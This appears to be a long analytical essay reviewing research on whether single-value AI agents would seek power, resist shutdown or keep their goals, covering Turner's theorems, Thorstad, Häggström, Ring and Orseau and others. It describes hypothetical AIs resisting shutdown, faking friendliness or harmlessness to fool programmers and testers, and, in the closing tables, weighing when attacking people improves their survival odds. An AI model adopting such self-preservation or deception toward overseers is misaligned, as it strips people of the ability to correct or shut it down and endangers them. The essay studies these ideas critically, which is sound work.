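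Mark Waser, an AI researcher, expects fear of retaliation to keep a clever machine sociable. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), he repeats his 2008 argument that any intelligence with enough foresight will realise that disregard for others works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He also reports an objection from Fox and Shulman (2010), who asked in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* what happens if the AI is too powerful for people to threaten.

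Waser answers that a group of diverse minds will outperform one enormous mind, so being sociable is the better strategy in the long run whether or not anyone can threaten the machine. Even if that is true, a machine could get this diversity from other machines instead of humans. Waser also concedes that a badly designed intelligence might behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept his reasoning for machines that aren't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They think it fails once a machine has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which here would mean that it could rearrange the human region as it liked and nobody could stop it.

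Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that an AI can have reason to trade with people even if it has no goodwill toward them. The AI in the paper's example wants to make paperclips, gives human welfare zero weight, and needs zinc that people own. It would most like to steal the zinc unpunished, would next prefer to buy it, and would least like to steal it and be punished. If people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, they will punish it, and the AI will buy the zinc because it foresees this.

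Thompson then supposes that people cannot punish an AI and argues that they can still avoid the worst outcome. They might be able to flee to a rival AI, which would give each AI a reason not to take too much. A patient AI with no rivals might take part of what people produce each year, like a ruler who taxes his subjects instead of plundering them. An AI with no long-term stake in people might even pay in advance for goods that they would otherwise refuse to make. People are worse off in each case than in the one before, but Thompson thinks the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

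All three arrangements depend on the AI wanting something that people will keep producing. A king taxes his peasants because he can't get the harvest without them. If a machine could farm the same land at ten times the yield, a patient machine would have more reason to replace the peasants, since it would benefit from the larger harvests for longer. Thompson's argument therefore seems most convincing for a period when machines are very powerful but still need human workers, and it is hard to know how long that period would last.

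### What the model leaves out

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, buying and stealing are both just actions that bring in resources. The modeller decides how much each brings in, so the model can't show which one yields more in the real world. It shows only that an indifferent agent will choose whichever does more for its goal.

The agent is also unrealistically good at choosing plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that finding the very best plan is impossible in any realistic setting, and that assuming an agent can do so is close to assuming it knows everything. Real systems rely on approximations and rules of thumb. If the best plan strips a region of its resources, a powerful enough approximate maximiser would probably strip it too, provided it could work out how. But the model does not establish how capable a system must be before it behaves this way.

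Because the regions in the model are independent, the agent can harm the village only by acting there, usually to get resources. A real agent's harm would be less contained. A factory can poison a river that runs through the next valley even if its owners want nothing from the people who live there.

The agent also has no body or hardware in any region of the model. Nobody can unplug it, so it has no reason to remove people to avoid being switched off. A capable maximiser in the real world would usually have that reason, whether it valued paperclips or its own survival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a makeshift way to represent the agent's death in the model, by adding a rule that if certain regions enter certain states, all its later actions have no effect.

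The agent also has no rivals of similar power. Other agents can exist in the model, but only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions, and the agent must be able to predict those responses. Under the model's rules for resources, people in a region can keep or destroy whatever the agent sends there, but they can't touch the rest of its resources or help people in another region. They therefore can't impose the kind of punishment that Thompson's argument starts from, such as fining the AI or cutting off its electricity everywhere.

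## Whether the argument holds for most goals and for very capable agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what one agent with one known utility function would do. The concern about single-value agents in general also depends on two assumptions. The first is that most of the values such an agent might have would give it a reason to stay switched on and gain power. The second is that a very capable agent would keep its one value rather than reconsider and reject it. Philosophers have disputed both.

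### Shutdown against three other outcomes

Suppose an engineer is about to switch off a robot, and the robot can either allow it or stay on and bring about any one of three lasting outcomes. Nobody knows what the robot wants, so we treat every ranking of the four outcomes, including shutdown, as equally likely. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of ranking first, so the robot has a three in four chance of staying on. If staying on led to 999 possible outcomes, the chance would be 999 in 1,000. The robot usually stays on because doing so gives it more outcomes to choose from, even though we haven't assumed that it values survival for its own sake.

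Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states and the agent's action determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number and serves as the agent's utility function. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave.

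Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to different states, so their theorems don't require a goal to be drawn at random. If a function scores shutdown highest, swapping the scores of shutdown and A makes A highest, and the agent stays on. Different starting functions always give different functions after the swap, so at least as many reassignments favour staying on as favour shutdown. Swapping shutdown with B or with C gives two more functions that favour staying on. Of the 24 possible orders of four outcomes, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour staying on.

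Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they take the reward an agent could collect from a state and average it over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}$ is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state $s$ if its reward function were $R$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't affect that reward, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger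 of two random numbers.

Suppose a ghost in the video game Pac-Man is waiting on the left, while the rest of the maze leads to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions favour not turning left, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that at least as many reassignments favour one choice as favour the other, counting every reassignment equally. They acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good one.

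The shutdown theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare the shutdown state with the next state it would reach by staying on, and a random ranking would favour each half the time. Even for patient agents, Turner and colleagues found an environment in which seeking power is a detour from the best course of action under most reward functions.

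They also assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world that it can observe completely, which trained systems rarely do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral dissertation (2022), extends the results to many non-optimal decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that a change in their settings can point them at a different goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), as described in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), extend the results to agents that learn a goal in training. They argue that an agent with some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But this too is a mathematical argument, and it assumes that training gives the agent such a goal.

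A system may learn to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded, as Thorstad pointed out in his 2024 paper on the theorems. It might learn a complicated set of internal processes that don't amount to maximising anything. The theorems can't settle this because they don't model training.

Turner and colleagues also do not establish that an agent seeking power would take it from people. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. An agent can gain power in their sense by putting itself in a better position to save whales. To conclude that an agent would strip a village of its resources, one also needs something like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model and the assumption that the agent gives the village little or no weight.

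### Usefulness and pursuit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that this is enough to make an agent pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that predicting humanity's permanent disempowerment requires showing that many agents would pursue power to that extreme degree, which is much stronger than the claim that they would pursue some power.

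The bank example shows that people won't necessarily rob a bank just because money is useful. It doesn't answer the concern about a single-value agent, which has no concern for fairness or welfare to weigh against the money. Here Thorstad's objection is really to the premise that an AI would have only one value. But his point about degree still applies, because an agent seems to need very little power to satisfy some single values.

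*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) considers a powerful AI whose one task is to clean the dust from a single room. Even if its goal protected the furniture, the AI might use a large share of the world's resources to recheck its work forever, because each check would slightly reduce the chance that it had missed a speck. This depends on the AI being a strict maximiser, since one that stopped once the room was probably clean would need far fewer resources.

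### Counting outcomes

Thorstad also shows that the shutdown theorem depends heavily on how one divides up the outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the robot can still choose A, B or C instead. A random ranking of the twelve outcomes puts a Dreamland state first three times in four, so the robot should usually choose Dreamland, by the same reasoning that implied it would resist shutdown.

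Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two possible answers. They could accept the result, in which case engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and value them accordingly. He is somewhat sympathetic to the second answer, but points out that they would have to give up predicting behaviour by counting outcomes.

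If we know what the agent values, it does seem right to say that it will avoid Dreamland. A paperclip maximiser makes no paperclips while counting sheep, so all nine Dreamland states score the same as shutdown and it avoids them all. But it avoids them because of what it values, and the number of outcomes on either side makes no difference.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent maximises its own values, not reshuffled versions of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her. Most ways of reassigning a decent person's values among these acts would favour a crime. But a decent person isn't decent by luck, and adding more crimes to the list doesn't make crime more tempting. Thorstad thinks the same could be true of an AI with good, if imperfect, training.

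Turner and colleagues allow for part of this. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking if we know nothing else about it. They add that designers who can choose the function may still find it hard to pick one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. We can't tell how hard from the theorems alone, or from Thorstad's example of the old lady, since people don't acquire their values the way machines do.

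### Random goals and single values

A shuffled ranking is also a poor model of a single value. Shuffling could put a world with seven paperclips at the top, one with eight at the bottom and one with nine in the middle. An agent that values paperclips always ranks a world with more of them above a world with fewer. So even if 99 per cent of shuffled rankings favoured staying on, the share of single values that did so could be higher or lower.

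This matters for an argument against power-seeking too. In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what to expect of an agent with randomly selected desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds only that such an agent tends to keep its options open, keep its current goals and leave less to chance. Gallow finds no such tendency towards self-preservation and concludes, in a passage that Clark quotes, that "we should not give better than even odds" to an agent making choices that promote its own survival. He also argues that disempowering people might close off some of an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

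In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that Gallow's negative results assume random sampling from all possible desires. Real AI systems will get their goals from human intentions, training materials and technical limits. Bales and colleagues take this as a reason for both sides to examine the goals future systems are likely to have. If the particular goal matters so much, Tarsney's doubts about how much the general claim can predict also make sense.

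The premise holds for a single value if the agent would get more of what it values by continuing to operate and by having more resources. Both conditions are true for winning chess games, making paperclips, proving theorems and planting trees, and for most other goals people would build a machine to pursue. Neither is true for an agent that wants only to be switched off. Nobody has a good way to say what fraction of all possible values the premise covers.

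Clark also argues without sampling goals. Like the chess robot, an agent with any goal that takes time can expect to achieve less of that goal if people can override the agent. Clark concludes that the structure of the agent's problem matters more than the content of its value. Two agents with the same harmless-sounding goal can differ greatly in how dangerous they are if only one understands that people might stop it.

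This perhaps understates how much a goal's content matters, since Clark's argument has exceptions that depend on it. An agent whose goal requires its overseers to exist and do well can't gain by getting rid of them, though Clark thinks it could still gain by making sure they never used the override. The argument also covers only agents that treat their goals as settled. An agent unsure of its goal, or of its own competence, might want people to be able to correct it. Clark also concedes that the argument can't predict behaviour, because it shows the direction of an incentive but not its size. The agent might remove its overseers, obey them, influence them or make itself indispensable to them, depending on which was easiest.

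### Whether an AI would improve itself

The argument about single-value agents also assumes that they are very capable, and in many accounts an AI becomes very capable by improving itself. Salib, a law professor, argues that a paperclip maximiser would often have a better reason not to improve itself, even though getting better at making paperclips seems an obvious reason to do it. An improved AI could threaten the original in much the same way that a very capable AI threatens people.

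Suppose a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The new AI finds steel in the original's hardware and starts taking that hardware apart. Giving the new AI a copy of the original's goal may not help. If the original gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, the new AI will get credit only for its own, and will be a stronger competitor to the original.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and ensuring that an improved version keeps its goal. An AI that could improve itself might go ahead if it didn't recognise the risk, but would hold back if it did and couldn't yet control an improved version. He expects AIs of roughly human ability to hold back for this reason, and predicts that progress would pause at that level for a while if it were up to them.

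The steel-collecting machine shows that the original needs to get its successor's goal right. The competing copy is a problem only if the value refers to the agent itself. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, could welcome a better successor even if the successor scrapped it for parts. Salib's argument also does not challenge the other premises. He accepts the usual argument that a capable AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous, and notes that people might build such a machine without help from AI.

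### Whether a very capable agent would keep its value

In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent AI would be beyond human control refers to *general intelligence*, which includes all the cognitive abilities that people have, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to *instrumental intelligence*, skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. Müller and Cannon argue that because general intelligence includes ethical reasoning, an AI that was better than people at all of these abilities would work out that it was wrong to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips and would change its goal.

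Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk readily imagine it thinking that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also think that killing people is bad, or that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Thorstad calls this the "wise fool" problem, because the machine is supposed to be wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see any reason not to.

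The mathematician Olle Häggström, replying to them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), agrees that the machine could have all these thoughts. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it can only judge "better" by the number of paperclips. The goal that leads to more paperclips will nearly always be the one it already has.

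He treats the Go player's moral thoughts the same way. If "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" means that the machine would win fewer games, the sentence is false, and a very intelligent machine would know that. If it means that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the machine could see that this was true and still not care. Turner makes the same distinction in his dissertation, between an AI knowing what people wanted and doing it.

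The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. This is right about agents that fit the definition of a maximiser, but it doesn't tell us whether a real machine with great general intelligence would fit it. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. That is some evidence that GPT-4o isn't a single-value agent, but it isn't evidence that a single-value agent would refuse.

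Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of this kind is possible. Such a goal might be impossible if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any agent that knows them must act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He adds that people might not be safe even if they were. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent AI might replace people with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

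Bales and colleagues answer Müller and Cannon with historical examples. Many people with general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their consciences and reforming, so general intelligence doesn't reliably correct dangerous goals in people. But these people had many values, some of them terrible, so they aren't direct evidence that a mind with only one value could exist.

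### Reasons to change one's own goal

Häggström's test is that an agent should change its goal when the change would serve its current goal. He imagines a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and has captured a paperclip maximiser whose code it can read. If the maximiser refuses to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser complies, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Complying would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its own goal.

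Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, look at less dramatic cases, many of them about promises. To use invented figures, suppose Alice can help an AI make 10 extra paperclips, and it promises her wire worth 3 paperclips in return. Once she has helped, the AI does better by keeping the wire. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. Now suppose it openly rewrites its utility function to subtract 5 for every broken promise. Breaking its promise to Alice would then score 10 − 5 = 5 and keeping it would score 10 − 3 = 7, so the AI will keep it. Alice sees this and helps, and the AI ends up with 7 more paperclips than under its old utility function.

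It is also no longer a single-value agent, since it now cares about promises as well as paperclips. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most such cases. The agent must expect the change to serve its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and the others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

Because of the second condition, whether an agent keeps its original goal depends on its surroundings. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no need to impress anyone and can keep its goal. An agent that faces a few powerful others will probably change its goal somewhat. If it has many equally capable rivals and can barely survive, Miller and colleagues expect it to replace almost all of its original goal with one that helps it survive, largely by influencing how its rivals treat it. They regard this as a counterexample to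 a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal could go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. It doesn't contradict the weaker claim that each such combination could exist in some environment.

An agent might change its utility function for people's benefit while it still needed their cooperation. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip AI expects its programmers to switch it off, so it changes itself to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. The change is real, and when the AI later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But fooling the programmers into thinking it was friendly would have served its original goal even better, so they are safe only if they can check its utility function. Changes can also work against people. Omohundro suggested that an agent might add a taste for costly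 revenge to its utility function to deter attackers.

### If the one value is already survival

Much of the dispute over power-seeking doesn't affect a survival agent. Turner, Gallow and Clark all ask whether an agent with some other goal would have a reason to stay in existence, and a survival agent has that reason by definition. Gallow's even odds and Thorstad's complaint about counting outcomes therefore don't apply to it. It might even choose Dreamland, if it would go on existing there and nobody could shut it down. Thorstad's question about degree still applies, because an agent can want to survive without needing to control the world. The answer depends on what threatens the agent and what stopping the threat would require.

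Salib's argument applies especially strongly to an agent that values only its own survival. A paperclip maximiser can accept a successor that makes more paperclips, but a survival agent gains nothing from a successor that outlives it, unless its utility function counts the successor as the same agent. Müller and Cannon's objection applies here as it does to any other single value, because if moral truths can motivate every intelligent mind, they can motivate one that cares only about its own existence.

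Häggström's reply works less well for an agent that values only its own survival. A paperclip maximiser usually keeps its goal because a different goal would mean fewer paperclips. A survival agent can adopt a new goal without losing anything it values, as long as it counts the rewritten machine as itself and the new goal doesn't later lead it to risk its existence. If people would switch off a machine that cared only about itself but keep one that cared about them, a survival agent would have a reason to start caring about them, or to pretend to.

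## An agent that values only its own survival

A machine's hardware, program and goals can each outlast the others, so it isn't obvious what a survival agent would count as itself. Anyone building one would have to decide what must continue, and that decision would greatly affect how the agent behaved.

### What has to survive

Suppose the agent runs on one computer in a warehouse in Rotterdam. If it values only the survival of that computer, it would not care about a backup of its software in Madrid. It would want the warehouse to have a sound roof and good locks, and it would fight anyone who came to recycle the machine. But it would not object if an engineer wiped the disk and installed a different program, because the computer would still be intact.

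An agent that values only the survival of its code can copy itself out of the warehouse in Rotterdam. Once another machine is running the same program, a fire at the warehouse would not threaten its survival. But it would refuse updates, even one that fixed a dangerous fault, because the updated program would be a different program.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the self could be a set of goals. An AI could then preserve itself by making copies or improved versions, as long as they shared its goals. This is easy to picture for a paperclip maximiser, but it is close to circular for an agent that values only its own survival, since its only goal would be for that same goal to go on existing somewhere.

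The agent's behaviour also depends on how it values copies of itself. If it needs only one copy of its code to exist, a few spare computers can make its survival very secure. If its utility rises with the number of copies, it is an output maximiser whose product is itself, and it wants computers for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser wants steel. If it values only the particular copy that is making the decision, it places no value on the survival of the others, which may be competitors.

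A copy can also exist without running. An agent that counts being stored as survival has little reason to resist shutdown, as long as someone preserves the stored copy. The worry about survival agents is mostly about those that count only the time they spend running.

### An end or a means

The chess robot blocks the socket because it can't win games while it is off. A survival agent blocks the socket too, but it has no further purpose. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, writes the two cases as formulas. An agent with survival as its final value maximises

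$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]$$

where the term $\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]$ is 1 if the agent exists at time $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with survival as a means maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward it collects for something else, such as winning at chess. In both formulas, $\gamma$ gives later times less weight. A dead agent usually collects no reward, so the two sums often favour the same actions. Altman argues that watching an agent's behaviour therefore can't reliably show which kind it is.

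Making survival conflict with another goal may help distinguish an agent that values only survival from one that values the other goal. If engineers offer to scrap the agent and install a machine that makes more paperclips, a paperclip maximiser may accept, while a survival agent would refuse. But a survival agent that suspected a test would have a reason to accept, in order to look harmless.

Altman looks instead for a difference in the statistical structure of an agent's recorded behaviour. The method told the two kinds apart every time in small simulated grids, where he knew the right answer because he had set the agents' goals. It also wrongly flagged 40 per cent of one group of control agents. Nobody knows a large language model's goals in this way, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that current tests of such models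 can't distinguish even instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to the test scenarios.

### Where the value could come from

Someone might build a survival agent on purpose. Bengio and colleagues point out that some people would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and others might give an AI a wish to live just to make it seem more human.

Training could also lead a model to value its own survival. Language models learn by predicting text written by people, most of whom wanted to stay alive. Bengio and colleagues expect the models to absorb human goals, including self-preservation, along with human language. But a model that learns this way also absorbs many other goals, so imitation alone is unlikely to produce an agent with a single value.

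Survival could also start as a means and become an end. A strict maximiser wouldn't choose this change, for the reason Häggström gives, but training could cause it by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, so it had apparently learned to pursue something that had only coincided with the reward. Staying switched on coincides with nearly every reward an AI gets, so an AI might come to value that too. This is a guess, since the coin game shows only that training can make this sort of substitution.

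Animals fear death because of natural selection, and an essay published by Human Progress argues that machines are unlikely to acquire that fear any other way. A chess program doesn't resist being switched off just before checkmate, because its goal doesn't extend beyond the game. According to the essay, people who expect more capable machines to resist are projecting the psychology of evolved creatures onto them. Developers keep the AI systems that are friendly and obedient, so the process is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. The essay makes an exception for AIs that copy themselves outside human control or compete to reproduce, which it predicts will become as hard to get rid of as weeds.

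Bengio and colleagues think self-preservation will arise mainly as an instrumental goal, which requires no evolution. They also think commercial and military competition is already selecting for AIs that act more independently. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, describes how usefulness could lead to resistance. Long projects need an agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle, but an agent that never gives up may treat a shutdown order as another obstacle. Customers who pay for persistence might therefore also get some resistance to shutdown.

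The comparison with dogs is also only partly reassuring. Thousands of years of breeding have made dogs obedient, but a dog still runs from a fire because breeders started with an animal that already wanted to live. Developers of language models start with human writing.

As a safeguard, the essay proposes giving AI systems only conditional goals, which apply while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. The "while running" condition offers less protection than it seems to, because a maximiser that gets credit for every paperclip it makes while running will get more credit by running longer. The essay also suggests cutting the reward to zero if the system ever resists shutdown. This would require defining resistance, and an agent could make itself indispensable without obviously resisting shutdown.

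Even so, the essay's doubts apply more strongly to an AI that values only survival than to one that seeks survival as a means to other goals. Ordinary training seems more likely to produce an AI with several values, which might include survival. An AI that valued only survival would probably require a designer who wanted one, or a long period of uncontrolled copying.

### Machines that look after themselves

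Some researchers want to build machines that care about staying alive, but not only about that. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have a "meta-goal of self-preservation". They base the idea on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within the limits it needs to survive. They regard feelings as the mind's expression of how the body is doing, and think a machine with something similar might have a reason to care about what it does. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares a low battery to hunger and an overheated motor to feeling too hot.

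A system can maintain homeostasis without maximising anything. A thermostat stops heating once the room is warm enough, and a robot could charge its battery to 80 per cent and then go back to work. But an agent that valued only its own survival would keep looking for ways to make a flat battery less likely.

A later paper that Damasio co-wrote, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to proposing a survival agent. It advocates machines that can die, meaning they can reach a state from which they can never act effectively again, and that try to avoid this over long periods. They would do this by maximising *empowerment*, roughly their influence over what happens to their surroundings. Empowerment is close to what Turner and colleagues call power, so the proposal deliberately builds in much of what writers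 on AI risk fear.

Christov-Moore and colleagues are hopeful because a vulnerable agent depends on others, so it would have a reason to keep them alive and capable. It might also come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself. They also expect the agent to avoid drastic actions it couldn't undo.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that vulnerability alone doesn't make an agent care for others. Two agents each had to keep their own condition stable to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition did not care for its partner. It did so only when its own drive included the partner's condition, which amounts to giving it a second value. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine motivated to persist might resist shutdown, but they suspect that a powerful machine with no stake in the world would be more dangerous.

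### Ring and Orseau's survival agent

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) precisely defined the survival agent. They based it on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau put their agent's code inside its environment, where other things can read and overwrite it.

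At each time step, the survival agent's utility is 1 if its code is the same as the original and 0 otherwise. It maximises the total over a fixed number of future steps. It can still learn, because its record of past events is an input to the code and isn't part of it.

Understanding the environment helps this agent foresee dangers, so it has some reason to explore. But Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. In their example, one action is harmless and the other deletes the agent's code for one step before the environment restores it. Once the agent thinks the second action is likely enough to delete its code, it never tries that action again. If the action later became harmless, or became the only way to put out a fire, the agent wouldn't find out. A survival agent could therefore die because it was too cautious to explore, and it might be less capable than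 the general argument about single-value agents assumes.

Ring and Orseau's better-known result is about an agent that values reward. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to show it anything, including a perfect reward. An agent that would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5 will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. From then on it gets a reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens in the world, and only a change to its code could lower its reward.

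They show that the best possible reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent, under some special conditions:

- The agent already knows how its environment works and has nothing left to learn.
- It can still see the real world while the box supplies its reward, so it can watch for danger.
- Its code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" program that repeats the same action forever and sets the reward to 0.

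Under these conditions the reward is 1 whenever the original code is intact and 0 whenever it isn't, which is the survival agent's utility function. The condition about the simpleton is important because if the altered program kept setting the reward to 1, the agent would have no reason to prevent the alteration. Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning and expect agents that are still learning to behave similarly in the long run, but they argue for this less formally.

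If a robot is rewarded for washing dishes and finds a way to set the reward itself, it no longer needs to wash dishes, but it needs to stop anyone from undoing the change. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a bear that learns tricks for fish as a cub and realises, once grown, that it can take the fish. They add that such an AI would want to secure its electricity and spare parts, and so might want control over much of the economy. A designer could therefore create something like a survival agent without specifying survival as a goal.

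Ring and Orseau found that an agent that values knowledge resists the delusion box. It gains nothing from observations it has made up, so it keeps looking at the real world. It still protects itself, but only as a means to learning more.

### Rewards above and below zero

A small change in how designers number the rewards can make an agent seek death instead of avoiding it, or the reverse. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. The paper proves that agents like AIXI treat death as equivalent to getting a reward of 0 forever, even though nobody programmed in that 0.

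Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step of life, and death counts as 0. The agent then avoids dying. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, a step of life is also worth 0 and the agent doesn't care whether it lives. If they subtract 2, a step of life is worth −1, and the agent will take any action that kills it immediately and for certain. In ordinary decision theory, subtracting the same amount from every outcome doesn't change what an agent chooses. It does here because death stays at 0. Designers could avoid the problem by giving death its own reward and subtracting the same amount from it. Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can actually build may behave differently.

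They also prove that when an agent has to learn how dangerous its environment is, the longer it survives in a risky one, the surer it becomes that it is safe. For example, an agent might start out thinking it equally likely that it faces no danger and that it faces a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year. After surviving for a century, it thinks there is only about a 27 per cent chance that it is in danger. It can't correct itself by observing its own death, and even if it sees other machines die, its experience will always fit the theory that it alone can't die.

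This confidence doesn't extend to risks the agent has never taken. An AIXI agent that always avoids a cliff can keep believing that jumping off would kill it. It may therefore underestimate dangers it has long survived and overestimate ones it has never tested. If people are among the familiar dangers, it might see less need to act against them.

### When removing a threat pays

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with a strong self-preservation goal might find it rational to end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never disable it. In the extreme case, killing everyone would guarantee that people posed no further threat. An agent that maximises its chance of survival should find that guarantee attractive, but trying to get it could also endanger the agent more than anything else it did.

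We can compare the two dangers using invented figures. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that something destroys the agent or shuts it down. If the rate is constant at $h$, the agent's chance of surviving a century is $(1-h)^{100}$.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving a century | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 53.9 points |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 8.5 points |
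| 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |

Each cut helps, but by less than the one before. Suppose the agent can make a cut by attacking people, and a failed attack means its destruction. The attack pays only if

$$p \times S_{\text{after}} > S_{\text{before}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and the two $S$ terms are the chances of surviving the century with the lower and the current hazard rate. To go from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent by force, the agent needs a chance of success above about 40 per cent. To go from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, it needs about 91 per cent. An agent that is already fairly safe therefore has a good reason to avoid a fight.

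This conclusion depends on how the agent measures survival. The agent above cares only about being alive at the end of the century. Ring and Orseau's agent counts the time it survives within a fixed period, and another might count all the years it will ever live. The next table gives the chance of success each would need.

| Cut in hazard rate | Alive at the century's end | Years lived this century | Years lived in total |
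|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 40% | 66% | 10% |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 91% | 96% | 10% |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 10% |

The last column never rises. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent the agent can expect to live about 100 years, at 0.1 per cent about 1,000, and at 0.01 per cent about 10,000. Each tenfold cut in the hazard rate multiplies its expected life by ten, so the agent would repeatedly gamble at odds of nine to one against to get another cut. The result for the first agent is reassuring because that agent doesn't care about anything beyond the century.

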